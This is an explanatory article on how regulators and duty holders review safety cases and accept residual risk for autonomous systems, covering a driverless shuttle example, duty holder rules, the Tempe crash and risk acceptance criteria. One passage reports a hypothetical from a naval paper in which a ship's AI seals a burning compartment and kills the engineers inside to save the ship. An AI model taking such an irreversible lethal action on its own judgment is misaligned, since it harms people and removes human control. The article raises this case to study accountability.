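# How regulators and duty holders review residual risk and decide whether to accept an autonomous system's safety case

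## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to accept one?

A safety case is an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, for believing that a particular system can be used safely enough for a stated purpose and in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies and armed forces write them for the people who must decide whether a system may run, and developers of self-driving vehicles now do the same. Some risk remains after the engineers have done everything they planned, and a person or a public body has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

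*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The responses to these disasters included a recommendation that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems, in the hope of preventing a repeat.

### The basic terms

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions free from direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars and drones that choose their own routes. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after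 risk reduction, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Definitions*. In the ministry's guidance on munitions, *Safety Risk Management* (2026), the remaining risk is accepted only after engineers have identified and analysed the hazards, estimated and evaluated the risk, and reduced it.

The duty holder is the person or organisation with the legal or formal duty to control a risk, and is accountable if harm follows. In British defence this is an individual, whom the Ministry of Defence's glossary describes as having a personal duty of care towards the people under their command and the members of the public their operations may affect. On oil and gas installations it is usually a company. The *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* give the role to the operator of a production installation and to the owner of any other kind. A regulator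 is a public authority that can permit, refuse, restrict or stop the use of a system.

### A driverless shuttle as an example

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle on a fixed loop through a university campus, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and in no more than light rain. A person in a control room can order it to stop. The skeleton of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on the campus loop.
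  - Argument: take each hazard in the company's hazard log in turn, then consider what happens outside the permitted conditions.
  - Claim: the risk of hitting a pedestrian is low enough.
    - Evidence: brake measurements, and a report on 2,000 track trials with dummies.
  - Claim: the risk of hurting passengers by braking hard is low enough.
    - Evidence: deceleration records from runs with the shuttle full and empty.
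  - Claim: the shuttle recognises fog or heavy rain and stops in a safe place.
    - Evidence: trials in artificial fog, and tests of the control room's stop command.

The top claim means little until the company defines its terms. Hawkins does this for an insulin pump by stating which pump the claim covers, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" means. The shuttle company would likewise specify the vehicle and software version, the loop and its permitted conditions, and the level of risk that counts as safe enough. The split between operation inside and outside the permitted conditions follows the top-level pattern that Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues propose for autonomous systems.

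The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels about 2.8 metres in the half second before its brakes act. If it then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it travels another 5.1 metres, for a total stopping distance of roughly 8 metres. If it detected the dummy from at least 15 metres away in all 2,000 trials, it had more than enough room to stop each time.

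With no misses in 2,000 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3 in 2,000. At that upper limit, a shuttle that meets 500 pedestrians a day would miss about five a week. The figure also holds only if the dummies on the track resemble the people on the campus. So the company needs other support for the claim, perhaps a second kind of sensor that fails in different circumstances.

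A child may also step out from between parked cars four metres ahead. Better detection will not help, because the shuttle needs eight metres to stop. The company can slow it to 10 km/h beside parked cars, which cuts the stopping distance to about 2.7 metres. The shuttle could then stop for a child four metres ahead, but not for one who steps out at two metres. The likelihood of that low-speed collision and the injury it would cause are part of the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to run the shuttle with that risk.

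As Hawkins points out, safety arguments are mostly inductive, so the evidence can make the claim probable but not certain. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for defence projects, ranks deductive arguments as the strongest, because the conclusion is already implicit in the evidence. Inductive arguments, which go beyond the evidence, rank second, and arguments that depend on expert opinion or custom rank last. The shuttle's case contains all three. The stopping distance follows by arithmetic from the measurements, the detection claim extrapolates from a track to a campus, and the claim that the hazard log is complete rests largely on the opinion of the people who compiled it.

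Hawkins also recommends separating the risk argument from the confidence argument. The shuttle's braking distance belongs in the risk argument because it directly affects whether someone gets hurt. The calibration of the instruments that measured it belongs in the confidence argument, linked to the part of the risk argument that relies on the measurement. Readers struggle to find the core of a safety case that mixes the two.

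### Two ways of drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads show that one element supports another, and hollow ones attach context. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that nobody has developed yet, which helps reviewers find gaps.

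The alternative is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, which is named after its three basic elements. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim must be a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. The argument can be omitted where the link between the evidence and the claim is obvious, and context is written into the claim itself. The shuttle outline above is close to CAE. In GSN, the permitted weather and the definition of "safe enough" would appear as separate boxes beside the top goal.

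These diagrams also show where a system depends on others. The shuttle's last claim holds only while the control room has staff and a working radio link. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests recording such a dependence as an assumption, or arguing that one system is safe provided that another is in a certain configuration. Neither notation makes a weak argument stronger. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true, and leaves readers to decide whether they believe the top goal.

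### Why an argument and not a rulebook

A prescriptive rule requires a particular design feature or a minimum test result. A regulator can write one when it knows how a type of machine fails and which test will reveal the failure. When it doesn't know this, it can ask the developer to explain why the system is safe and then examine the explanation. Regulators use the two methods together. A shuttle would still have to meet fixed requirements for features such as brakes and lights, and its safety case would record that it did.

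Fixed tests leave more of a system's behaviour unchecked when the system is autonomous. Nobody can list in advance everything a vehicle will meet on a campus or a city street. Much of the software that recognises people and predicts their movements has learned from data, so there are no engineer-written rules for an inspector to check line by line. With no driver to notice an error and brake, the safety case must also cover the mistakes that a driver would have caught. The University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) describes a resulting shift in assurance, from trying to specify and test all behaviour towards continually assessing evidence and risk.

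International vehicle law has also moved toward safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety-case approach, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety. When the forum considered the drafts in March, Japan's representative said they relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs.

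The features that make a rulebook inadequate for autonomous systems also make a convincing safety case harder to write. Safety cases matured in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where systems had known boundaries, stable designs and familiar failure modes. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that generative and agentic AI lacks all three. A safety case is easier to write for a campus shuttle, because its route is fixed and its company can freeze the software.

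### Four acts that go by similar names

People often use "approve", "accept" and "endorse" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what anyone has decided. The words cover four separate acts, which might apply to the shuttle as follows.

| Act | What it settles | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the document | The safety case report is complete and fit to issue | The company's safety manager |
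| Agreeing that the argument is sound | The evidence supports the claims | An independent assessor, and the regulator for the parts it examines |
| Accepting the residual risk | The remaining risk is tolerable, and someone answers for it | The duty holder, here the company that runs the shuttle |
| Permitting operation | The shuttle may lawfully carry passengers | The regulator |

People sign the safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, nobody can approve the underlying body of evidence. To "agree" a report means to state that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" it means to state that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. To "authorise" it means to release it and accept responsibility, so the signature covers both the document and the project's share of the risk. The ministry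 warns that these words have different meanings in its other documents.

The inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod aircraft accident found that a tidy report can contain a bad argument. Even a safety case with a sound argument can conclude that the system is not safe enough. The ministry's procedure treats that as a valid outcome and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to accept the risk and use the system anyway.

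Regulators examine the argument, within limits. Under the *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) of NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, assessors generally assume that the operator's information is correct. They always look closely at certain core requirements, including the identification of major hazards, and for a new case they normally study at least three further topics in detail. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similar approach in its guidance for offshore inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. In that guidance, "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove", and inspectors don't have to verify the facts in a case before it is accepted. They should still find a case deficient if further risk reduction is reasonably practicable.

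The duty holder decides whether to accept the residual risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) allows only accountable persons to judge that a risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British test. Contractors may write the analysis but cannot make that judgement. The ministry's *Safety Risk* (2017) forbids a product from carrying risks that nobody has formally assessed and declared to meet the test, unless a duty holder has been told of them and has accepted them.

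Regulators give permission, which offshore regulators call acceptance. HSE describes accepting a safety case as giving permission, and operating an installation without an accepted case is an offence. HSE also states in the same guidance that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Permission does not shift responsibility to the regulator either. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its projects that they keep their safety duties even when they comply with a regulator.

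For robots and autonomous systems, the University of York's *Risk acceptance* draws the line between the last two acts differently. It says that approving operation requires the approving entities to accept the residual risk, which would make the regulator an accepter too. This is partly right, because a regulator that lets a shuttle onto a campus has judged, at least implicitly, that it is acceptable to expose the people walking there to the remaining risk. But the regulator has not taken on the job of controlling that risk, and the company cannot use the permit as a reason to stop looking for a safer speed.

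Acceptance in the full sense is therefore a recorded decision that the residual risk is tolerable and that the system may be used, usually under conditions. The shuttle, for example, might be allowed to run only in daylight and at no more than 10 km/h beside parked cars. The UK Ministry of Defence asks anyone who proceeds under conditions to work out how users will learn of the limits, who will enforce them and whether several limits might interact badly. NOPSEMA imposes conditions only in exceptional circumstances. Otherwise it prefers to reject the case, because it treats the need for conditions as a sign of poor quality.

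Any decision to accept a safety case is a judgement made on incomplete evidence, and later evidence can overturn it. The ministry's procedure calls for people to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life, and to take the system out of service if they find a serious enough problem. For example, if the shuttle failed to detect a pedestrian against a low winter sun, 2,000 successful trials under an overcast sky would do little to support its safety case.

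## Who accepts the residual risk, and who answers for it afterwards?

A campus shuttle that passes parked cars at 10 km/h can still hit a child who steps out two metres ahead. Whoever lets it run has accepted that risk, and the law assigns that responsibility in several ways. On offshore installations, the operating company accepts the risk and a regulator examines its reasoning. In British military aviation, a named officer accepts the risk. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister authorises a self-driving vehicle and a company remains responsible for how it drives.

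### The operator owns the risk

Until 1974, British lawmakers mostly wrote detailed workplace safety rules for one industry at a time, usually after accidents. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, describes how this changed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set general goals and left organisations to decide how to meet them. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire later emphasised the operator's role. In Cullen's view, safety is a job for the people whom a failure would directly affect, and operators write safety cases primarily to show themselves that their activities are safe.

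The reason for this is practical. The manufacturer can measure the shuttle's brakes, but the company that runs the loop knows that hundreds of students cross the road when lectures end. The company can also change the route, timetable or speed limit the same afternoon.

The company that accepts the residual risk also earns money from the service, so it has a reason to find the risk tolerable. A regulator checks the company's reasoning, although offshore regulators take most of the operator's facts on trust. Making the company the owner of the risk also leaves it somewhat unclear who within the company is responsible. A court can convict the company after an accident, but individuals have to read the hazard log and assess the risk. A safety manager may approve the hazard analysis, a programme director the timetable and a board the launch date, without any of them judging the whole risk. Some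 vehicle developers use release boards to bring those judgements together.

### A named officer accepts the risk

In the British armed forces, named duty holders are personally and legally accountable for the risk to life in their own area. The present structure followed the Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the 2006 aircraft accident. The Military Aviation Authority's *Aviation Duty Holder* describes three levels. The head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints operating duty holders, who hold two-star rank (an air vice-marshal, for example), and delivery duty holders, who usually command an air station.

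Duty holders answer to the Secretary of State for Defence through a chain that runs alongside the ordinary chain of command. Commanders may not direct or try to influence them in their air safety duties. The Military Aviation Authority wants some tension between safety and the pressure to deliver.

The level that owns a risk depends on how severe and how likely the outcome is. The Military Aviation Authority's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* grades severity by the worst credible outcome. "Catastrophic" means the death of three or more defence personnel involved in the activity, or of a single member of the public. "Critical" means one or two deaths among those personnel. "Major" and "minor" cover injuries. The grid below gives the rating.

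| Likelihood | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: several times a year | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Occasional: once or more a year | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Remote: once or more in ten years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable: unlikely in ten years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Under the Military Aviation Authority's rules, reissued in 2026 with updated terminology, delivery duty holders own low risks, operating duty holders own medium and high risks, and senior duty holders own very high risks. A station commander, as a delivery duty holder, cannot own the risk that a drone will kill a villager, however unlikely it is, because such a death counts as catastrophic and catastrophic risks are rated at least medium. The commander can own an improbable risk of killing one of the drone's ground crew, which is rated low.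 The rating determines only who owns a risk, so a low rating does not make a risk tolerable.

A weakness of the grid is that it rates one risk at a time. Suppose a drone has ten separate faults, each likely to kill a member of the public once in ten years. Each fault rates high and stays with the operating duty holder. Together they would kill someone about once a year, and a single risk of that size would go to the head of the service. The grid doesn't trigger that referral for the ten faults. An alert duty holder should still notice the combined risk, because the Military Aviation Authority requires duty holders to understand their overall exposure as well as each single risk.

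A risk should go up to the senior duty holder if an accident could provoke a public or parliamentary response, for instance because it would kill many people at once. The Secretary of State should hear of the risk before the senior duty holder accepts it. A duty holder who takes over a risk from a subordinate should report back on what happened to it. Duty holders may delegate the work of managing a risk, but they remain accountable for it.

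Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases*, a safety case has only one owner at a time. The senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the programme, owns it while the Ministry of Defence is buying the aircraft. The operating duty holder takes over before in-service flying puts anyone at risk. Test flying needs a separate case with its own owner, because it may rely on specially qualified crews and tightly controlled conditions that front-line squadrons won't have. Larger and higher-risk drones also need a safety case, but the lower-risk categories are exempt.

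Several parties check the safety case before the handover. At two stages of the funding process, the future operating duty holder endorses it and the regulator issues a statement of its own scrutiny. The regulator also reviews the full safety case report before the aircraft becomes active on the military register. The programme must also obtain independent assurance, perhaps from a safety auditor or another service's safety team. These assessors must be competent and free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure.

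Once the aircraft is in service, the checking is less independent. The operating duty holder carries out the yearly assurance, mainly through a working group they chair. If the way the aircraft is flown changes, the duty holder must "strongly consider" a new independent review, but can decide against one.

At least once a year, the operating duty holder also issues a Safety Statement, a formal, personal declaration that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable within a defined context. It includes any areas of concern and lists the risks that have been escalated to a higher level. However, the Military Aviation Authority points out that only a court can decide definitively, after an accident, whether the safety argument was valid.

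### A minister authorises the vehicle

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test for authorisation. It must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

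The other roles depend on whether the vehicle needs a person who can take over. If it does, that person is the user-in-charge. They are generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but they keep other duties, such as insuring it. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. A driverless taxi firm could hold this licence while its software supplier acted as the self-driving entity, or one company could do both jobs.

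If an authorised vehicle drives badly, the Secretary of State can order the company to put things right, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for companies to nominate an individual who can share that liability. Compensation is handled separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The victim claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

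The provisions on authorisation, operator licensing and the user-in-charge's immunity are not yet in force. In June 2025 the government set a target of implementing the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

The 2024 Act is clearer than the offshore rules about which company answers for the driving, but it does less than the military rules to hold an individual within that company responsible for judging the risk. A military duty holder answers personally for judging a risk tolerable. The Act's offence for nominated individuals concerns the information the company supplies, so someone who reported every fact honestly but then made a poor decision would not commit it.

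### One system, several organisations

The campus shuttle might have a manufacturer, a software supplier, a contractor that provides remote assistants, and an operator. One person at the operator may not be able to answer for all four.

Military aviation assumes that one person can answer for the residual risk. The Military Aviation Authority recognises that parts of a safety case may come from organisations that its owner does not directly control. The owner has to explain to the head of each organisation what it is responsible for and why that matters, and then make sure that the organisation does it. The organisations must report any deficiency that might affect the case.

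In commercial aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. According to the Military Aviation Authority, this works because commercial flights take place in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context. Driverless vehicles do not yet operate in such a context, particularly when a company enters a new city or changes its software every few weeks.

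Separate safety arguments can each be sound but inconsistent with each other. Suppose the shuttle's software supplier argues that stopping across a junction is safe because a remote assistant will respond within 10 seconds, while the remote assistance contractor has promised, and can prove, an average of 30 seconds. The shuttle will regularly block the junction for longer than the supplier's argument allows. The 2024 Act does not remove this problem, since the self-driving entity and the licensed operator could each say the other was responsible. A single owner could spot the mismatch if the contracts gave that person access to both arguments and the power to make one of the companies change.

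Software that learns from data creates a harder problem. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 naval engineering conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, considers whether the duty holder structure suits AI. The Royal Navy divides assurance between equipment authorities, who show that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities and commanding officers, who make sure people operate it safely. Britain similarly separates a vehicle's roadworthiness test from its driver's licence.

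An autonomous system takes over some of the operator's judgement, which neither training authorities nor equipment authorities have the means to assess. Training authorities know how to train people, but validating a model's training data takes data scientists. Equipment authorities cannot rely on their usual software certification when a model's decisions are unpredictable.

The paper gives the example of an AI that manages a ship's machinery. Fire breaks out in a compartment with engineers inside. The AI concludes that they can neither put it out nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve, so it seals the compartment and removes the oxygen. The engineers die and the ship survives. A human chief engineer might or might not have done the same, and could have to justify the choice in court. When the AI makes the choice, the duty holder has to answer for it, having accepted the system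 months earlier without knowing that this situation would arise.

Spayne and colleagues propose a third finding, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". A new system would receive interim accreditation, and full accreditation would follow only after extensive, closely monitored use. The navy could withdraw it at any time. Developers would also have to ask early whether the system needs autonomy. These are preliminary conclusions from doctoral research, and the assurance model is still hypothetical.

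The proposal would give duty holders better advice, but someone would still have to accept the risk during the interim period, when there is least evidence. Military aviation already provides for that decision. In the manual's model, a single safety case claims both that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its users operate it safely, so one owner has to consider both claims together.

Aviation lacks an agreed way of producing the evidence. In a notice, the Military Aviation Authority (2024) told developers to rely on rigorous trials, testing and evaluation where suitable AI standards did not exist. It has since replaced the notice with *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which gives guidance on AI in safety-related systems, including those that influence an aircraft's flight path.

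### Who answered for the Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and got it wrong each time, so it could not predict their path. Uber's engineers had suppressed some warnings because there were too many false alarms. They had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

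*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) uses the crash to test whether ordinary safety analysis identifies everyone whose decisions matter. It separates several meanings of "responsible". A person can have duties because of their role, help to cause an outcome, be legally liable for it, or deserve blame for it. People are often responsible in one sense but not another. For example, an engineer who follows good practice may still cause a fault without deserving blame for the harm that follows.

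They first drew a bow-tie diagram, a common method that puts a dangerous event in the middle, the barriers that should prevent it on the left and the measures that limit the harm on the right. The diagram explicitly named only Uber, the safety driver and the emergency services. It left out the regulators and Uber's directors, and only implied the missing second driver. Bow-ties do not normally show barriers that nobody has put in place.

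Ryan Conmy and colleagues then went through the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, and listed eleven as contributing causes. Six concern Uber, including its limited risk analysis, its weak safety culture and its failure to monitor its drivers. Three concern regulators and lawmakers, one the safety driver and one the pedestrian. The count does not measure blame, since they did not weigh the causes against each other. Even so, the legal outcome matched the list badly. Uber settled privately with the pedestrian's family, so no court tested its liability. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

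No regulator required Uber to produce a safety case or anything similar. As a result, according to Ryan Conmy and colleagues, nobody sufficiently scrutinised or challenged the system's residual risk. Uber's staff in effect accepted risk each time they made a trade-off, such as suppressing a warning or removing a driver, but no one had to assess the combined risk and accept responsibility for it. Under the military rules, cutting the crew from two to one would probably count as a significant change, and the duty holder would have to review the Safety Statement first.

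Britain's 2024 Act would not have closed this gap. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if a safety driver is there to intervene immediately, so the ordinary law on drivers still applies.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest adding an argument about roles to the safety case. It would identify every role connected with each risk and show that the role's contribution is acceptably small and that no role passes too much risk to another. Removing the second driver passed too much risk to the remaining driver, who had to do both jobs. But nobody can record every decision that affects safety in a large project, and the team has not yet developed a method for finding all the roles.

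### What the person accepting the risk needs

A duty holder has to be competent to judge the risk. The Military Aviation Authority treats experience of supervising flights as essential for operating and delivery duty holders, and earlier command of an aviation unit as highly desirable. Candidates should take an air safety course before they start, and the regulator's director must endorse them.

These criteria suit people who will be responsible for pilots and aircraft, but they are less useful for judging whether someone can assess a machine-learning system. When Spayne and colleagues interviewed twenty people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, most confused automated systems with autonomous ones, even though they knew their own equipment in detail. Duty holders do not need to be data scientists, just as they do not need to be engineers. They already appoint a chief air engineer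 to oversee engineering standards and a senior operator to check how crews fly. For an autonomous system, they would also need an adviser who can examine the training data and does not work for the supplier.

Duty holders need information before they decide whether to accept a risk. Military duty holders have a risk register, and they hold at least one meeting a year to weigh the risks across their area and another to scrutinise each safety case. They should also learn in good time of any budget measure that might affect safety. An incoming duty holder has to review every existing risk to life and be personally content with it. The head of the shuttle company would need to hear about software updates before installation, and to see near-miss reports and the remote assistants' actual response times.

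A duty holder's signature accepting a risk means little unless they have the authority to act on that risk. The Military Aviation Authority says that operating duty holders should have access to "all the levers necessary" to manage risk to life. They can ask for money to reduce a risk, and they should stop routine flying if they cannot show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. They can also formally object to another organisation's plans. If budget planners overrule the objection, a named person of at least two-star rank should own that decision, but nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

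Military operations are an exception. A commander may order an aircraft to fly outside the limits the duty holder has set, normally for no more than 72 hours. If the duty holder does not agree to extend the limits, the commander accepts the extra risk and has to justify it. A civilian company could adopt the same rule. If the shuttle's safety director refuses to let it run in heavy rain and the chief executive sends it out anyway, the chief executive should have to sign for the risk.

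## How much residual risk is acceptable?

A chief executive who sends the shuttle out in heavy rain and signs for the risk needs what engineers call an acceptance criterion, a stated level or test that the residual risk must meet. Several criteria are in common use, and the same vehicle can pass one and fail another.

In everyday speech, "safe" often means free from danger. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) calls this an absolute notion of safety. Engineers use a relative one, under which a system is safe if its risk is low enough. An automated vehicle can meet only the relative notion, because one cautious enough to remove all risk would hardly move. Laws based on the absolute notion could leave developers unsure what they have to show, or keep the vehicles off the road.

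### Five criteria and one shuttle

Suppose the company estimates that its shuttle would kill someone on the campus once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 deaths a year. The human-driven minibus it replaces had a rate of 0.002. The most exposed person is an attendant who works beside the busiest crossing all day and has a 2 in 100,000 chance each year of being killed by the shuttle. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the results of applying different criteria can differ.

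| Criterion | Test | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | Passes only after the company has taken every affordable measure |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB) | Overall risk is no higher than that of the system it replaces | Passes, with half the minibus's death rate |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Nobody's yearly chance of death rises by more than 1 in 100,000 | Fails, because of the attendant |
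| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Depends on how the passengers used to travel |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable | Depends on the comparison that the rules prescribe |

GAMAB comes from French railways and stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Because the comparison is overall, a designer can make one part of a system riskier if another part becomes safer. The criterion also carries over the old system's faults. If the minibus was badly driven, a mediocre shuttle will pass, and the company has no duty to do better.

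Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of children between 5 and 15, the age group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 put that rate at about 2 in 10,000 a year and allowed a new technology to add no more than a twentieth of it. The limit protects each individual, however much the technology benefits others. Its weakness is that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Child mortality has fallen since engineers chose the figure, so recalculating it would give a stricter limit.

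Positive risk balance compares the harm a new system prevents with the harm it introduces. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a positive balance a condition for licensing. If the shuttle attracts students who used to cycle along a busy main road, the company can count the cycling deaths this prevents. It could then use that benefit to its own passengers to offset a risk to pedestrians on campus.

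Absence of unreasonable risk is the usual standard in vehicle safety, but it means little without a comparison. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, has a similar definition but compares them with any manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Nolte and colleagues treat the two definitions as the same, but dropping "competently and carefully" allows more risk, because ordinary manual driving includes drunk and distracted driving. They also point out that neither regulation defines risk itself.

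### What ALARP costs

Under ALARP, risks fall into three bands. Britain's HSE has long set the upper limit of tolerability at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above that limit, the activity should not go ahead unless the circumstances are exceptional. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the duty holder has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The attendant's risk of 2 in 100,000 falls in this middle band, so the company must look for further measures even though its shuttle is twice as safe as the minibus.

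To decide what a safety measure is worth, British officials use the value of a prevented fatality, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. British transport appraisals have used values of roughly that size in recent years. Officials update the value for prices and incomes, so a safety case should use the latest one.

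The duty holder then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, because ALARP requires spending well beyond the point where costs equal benefits. HSE has no fixed formula for the factor. Values between about 2 and 10 are common, with higher ones for higher risks.

Take a measure that would avert 0.02 deaths a year for ten years:

- Deaths averted: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2
- Value of averting them: 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000
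- Spending required with a factor of 3: £1.2 million
- Spending required with a factor of 10: £4 million

The duty holder should adopt the measure if it costs £1 million and can decline it if it costs £5 million. At £2.5 million, the answer depends on the factor, and people could reasonably disagree. Each extra £100,000 on the value of a prevented fatality raises the lower threshold by £60,000 and the upper one by £200,000. The calculation leaves out injuries, which would raise the thresholds, and discounting of later years, which would lower them.

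Under the same method, the shuttle company would have to spend much less. Halving the shuttle's risk would avert 0.005 deaths over ten years, a benefit worth £10,000. Even with a factor of 10, the company would not have to spend more than £100,000. It could refuse a £300,000 sensor upgrade, but would struggle to justify not moving the attendant's post back from the kerb.

An ALARP assessment is only as good as the list of measures the duty holder considers. A company that never thinks of rerouting the shuttle away from the lecture halls won't find out that rerouting was reasonably practicable.

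### From a benchmark to a number

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian. It lists ALARP, MEM, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible grounds for accepting such risks, and allows others. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how a manufacturer can turn one of these grounds into a pass/fail test.

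Their example, taken from the standard, is automatic emergency braking. The system may brake for no reason, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. The standard requires that unintended braking be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a form of positive risk balance, since a system designed to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

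The manufacturer next calculates the benchmark by dividing the total distance vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles in one country travel 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 such collisions, the benchmark is one collision every 5 million km. The standard suggests using a high estimate for the distance and a low one for the collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. The manufacturer can also add a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the criterion becomes no more than one unintended braking event every 10 million km.

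The last step turns the criterion into a validation target, here a distance the car must drive without an event. For 95% confidence, this distance is about three times the interval in the criterion, or 30 million km. If the car brakes without cause before then, it has failed. The manufacturer cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because that would raise the chance of passing a car that is not good enough. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the manufacturer may have to modify the system and start again.

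Manufacturers look for ways to reduce the 30 million km of test driving. One is to account for how rarely unintended braking causes harm. Suppose another car is following closely one time in five, and its driver fails to stop one time in ten. Then only one unintended braking event in 50 causes a collision, so the acceptable rate rises to one event every 200,000 km and the required test distance falls to 600,000 km.

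That 50-fold saving depends entirely on the two fractions. If the driver behind actually fails to stop one time in five, a car that meets the target could cause twice as many collisions as the criterion allows. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method doesn't account for how confident the manufacturer is in each fraction. The fractions can also depend on the system itself, especially when it drives continuously, because it then influences the situations it gets into. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing test driving, including simulation, and concluded that all had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

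### The European figure

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, but it must take account of accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, where these are available. A footnote to that requirement, in point 7.1.1 of Annex II, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change that annex, so the figure remains in place.

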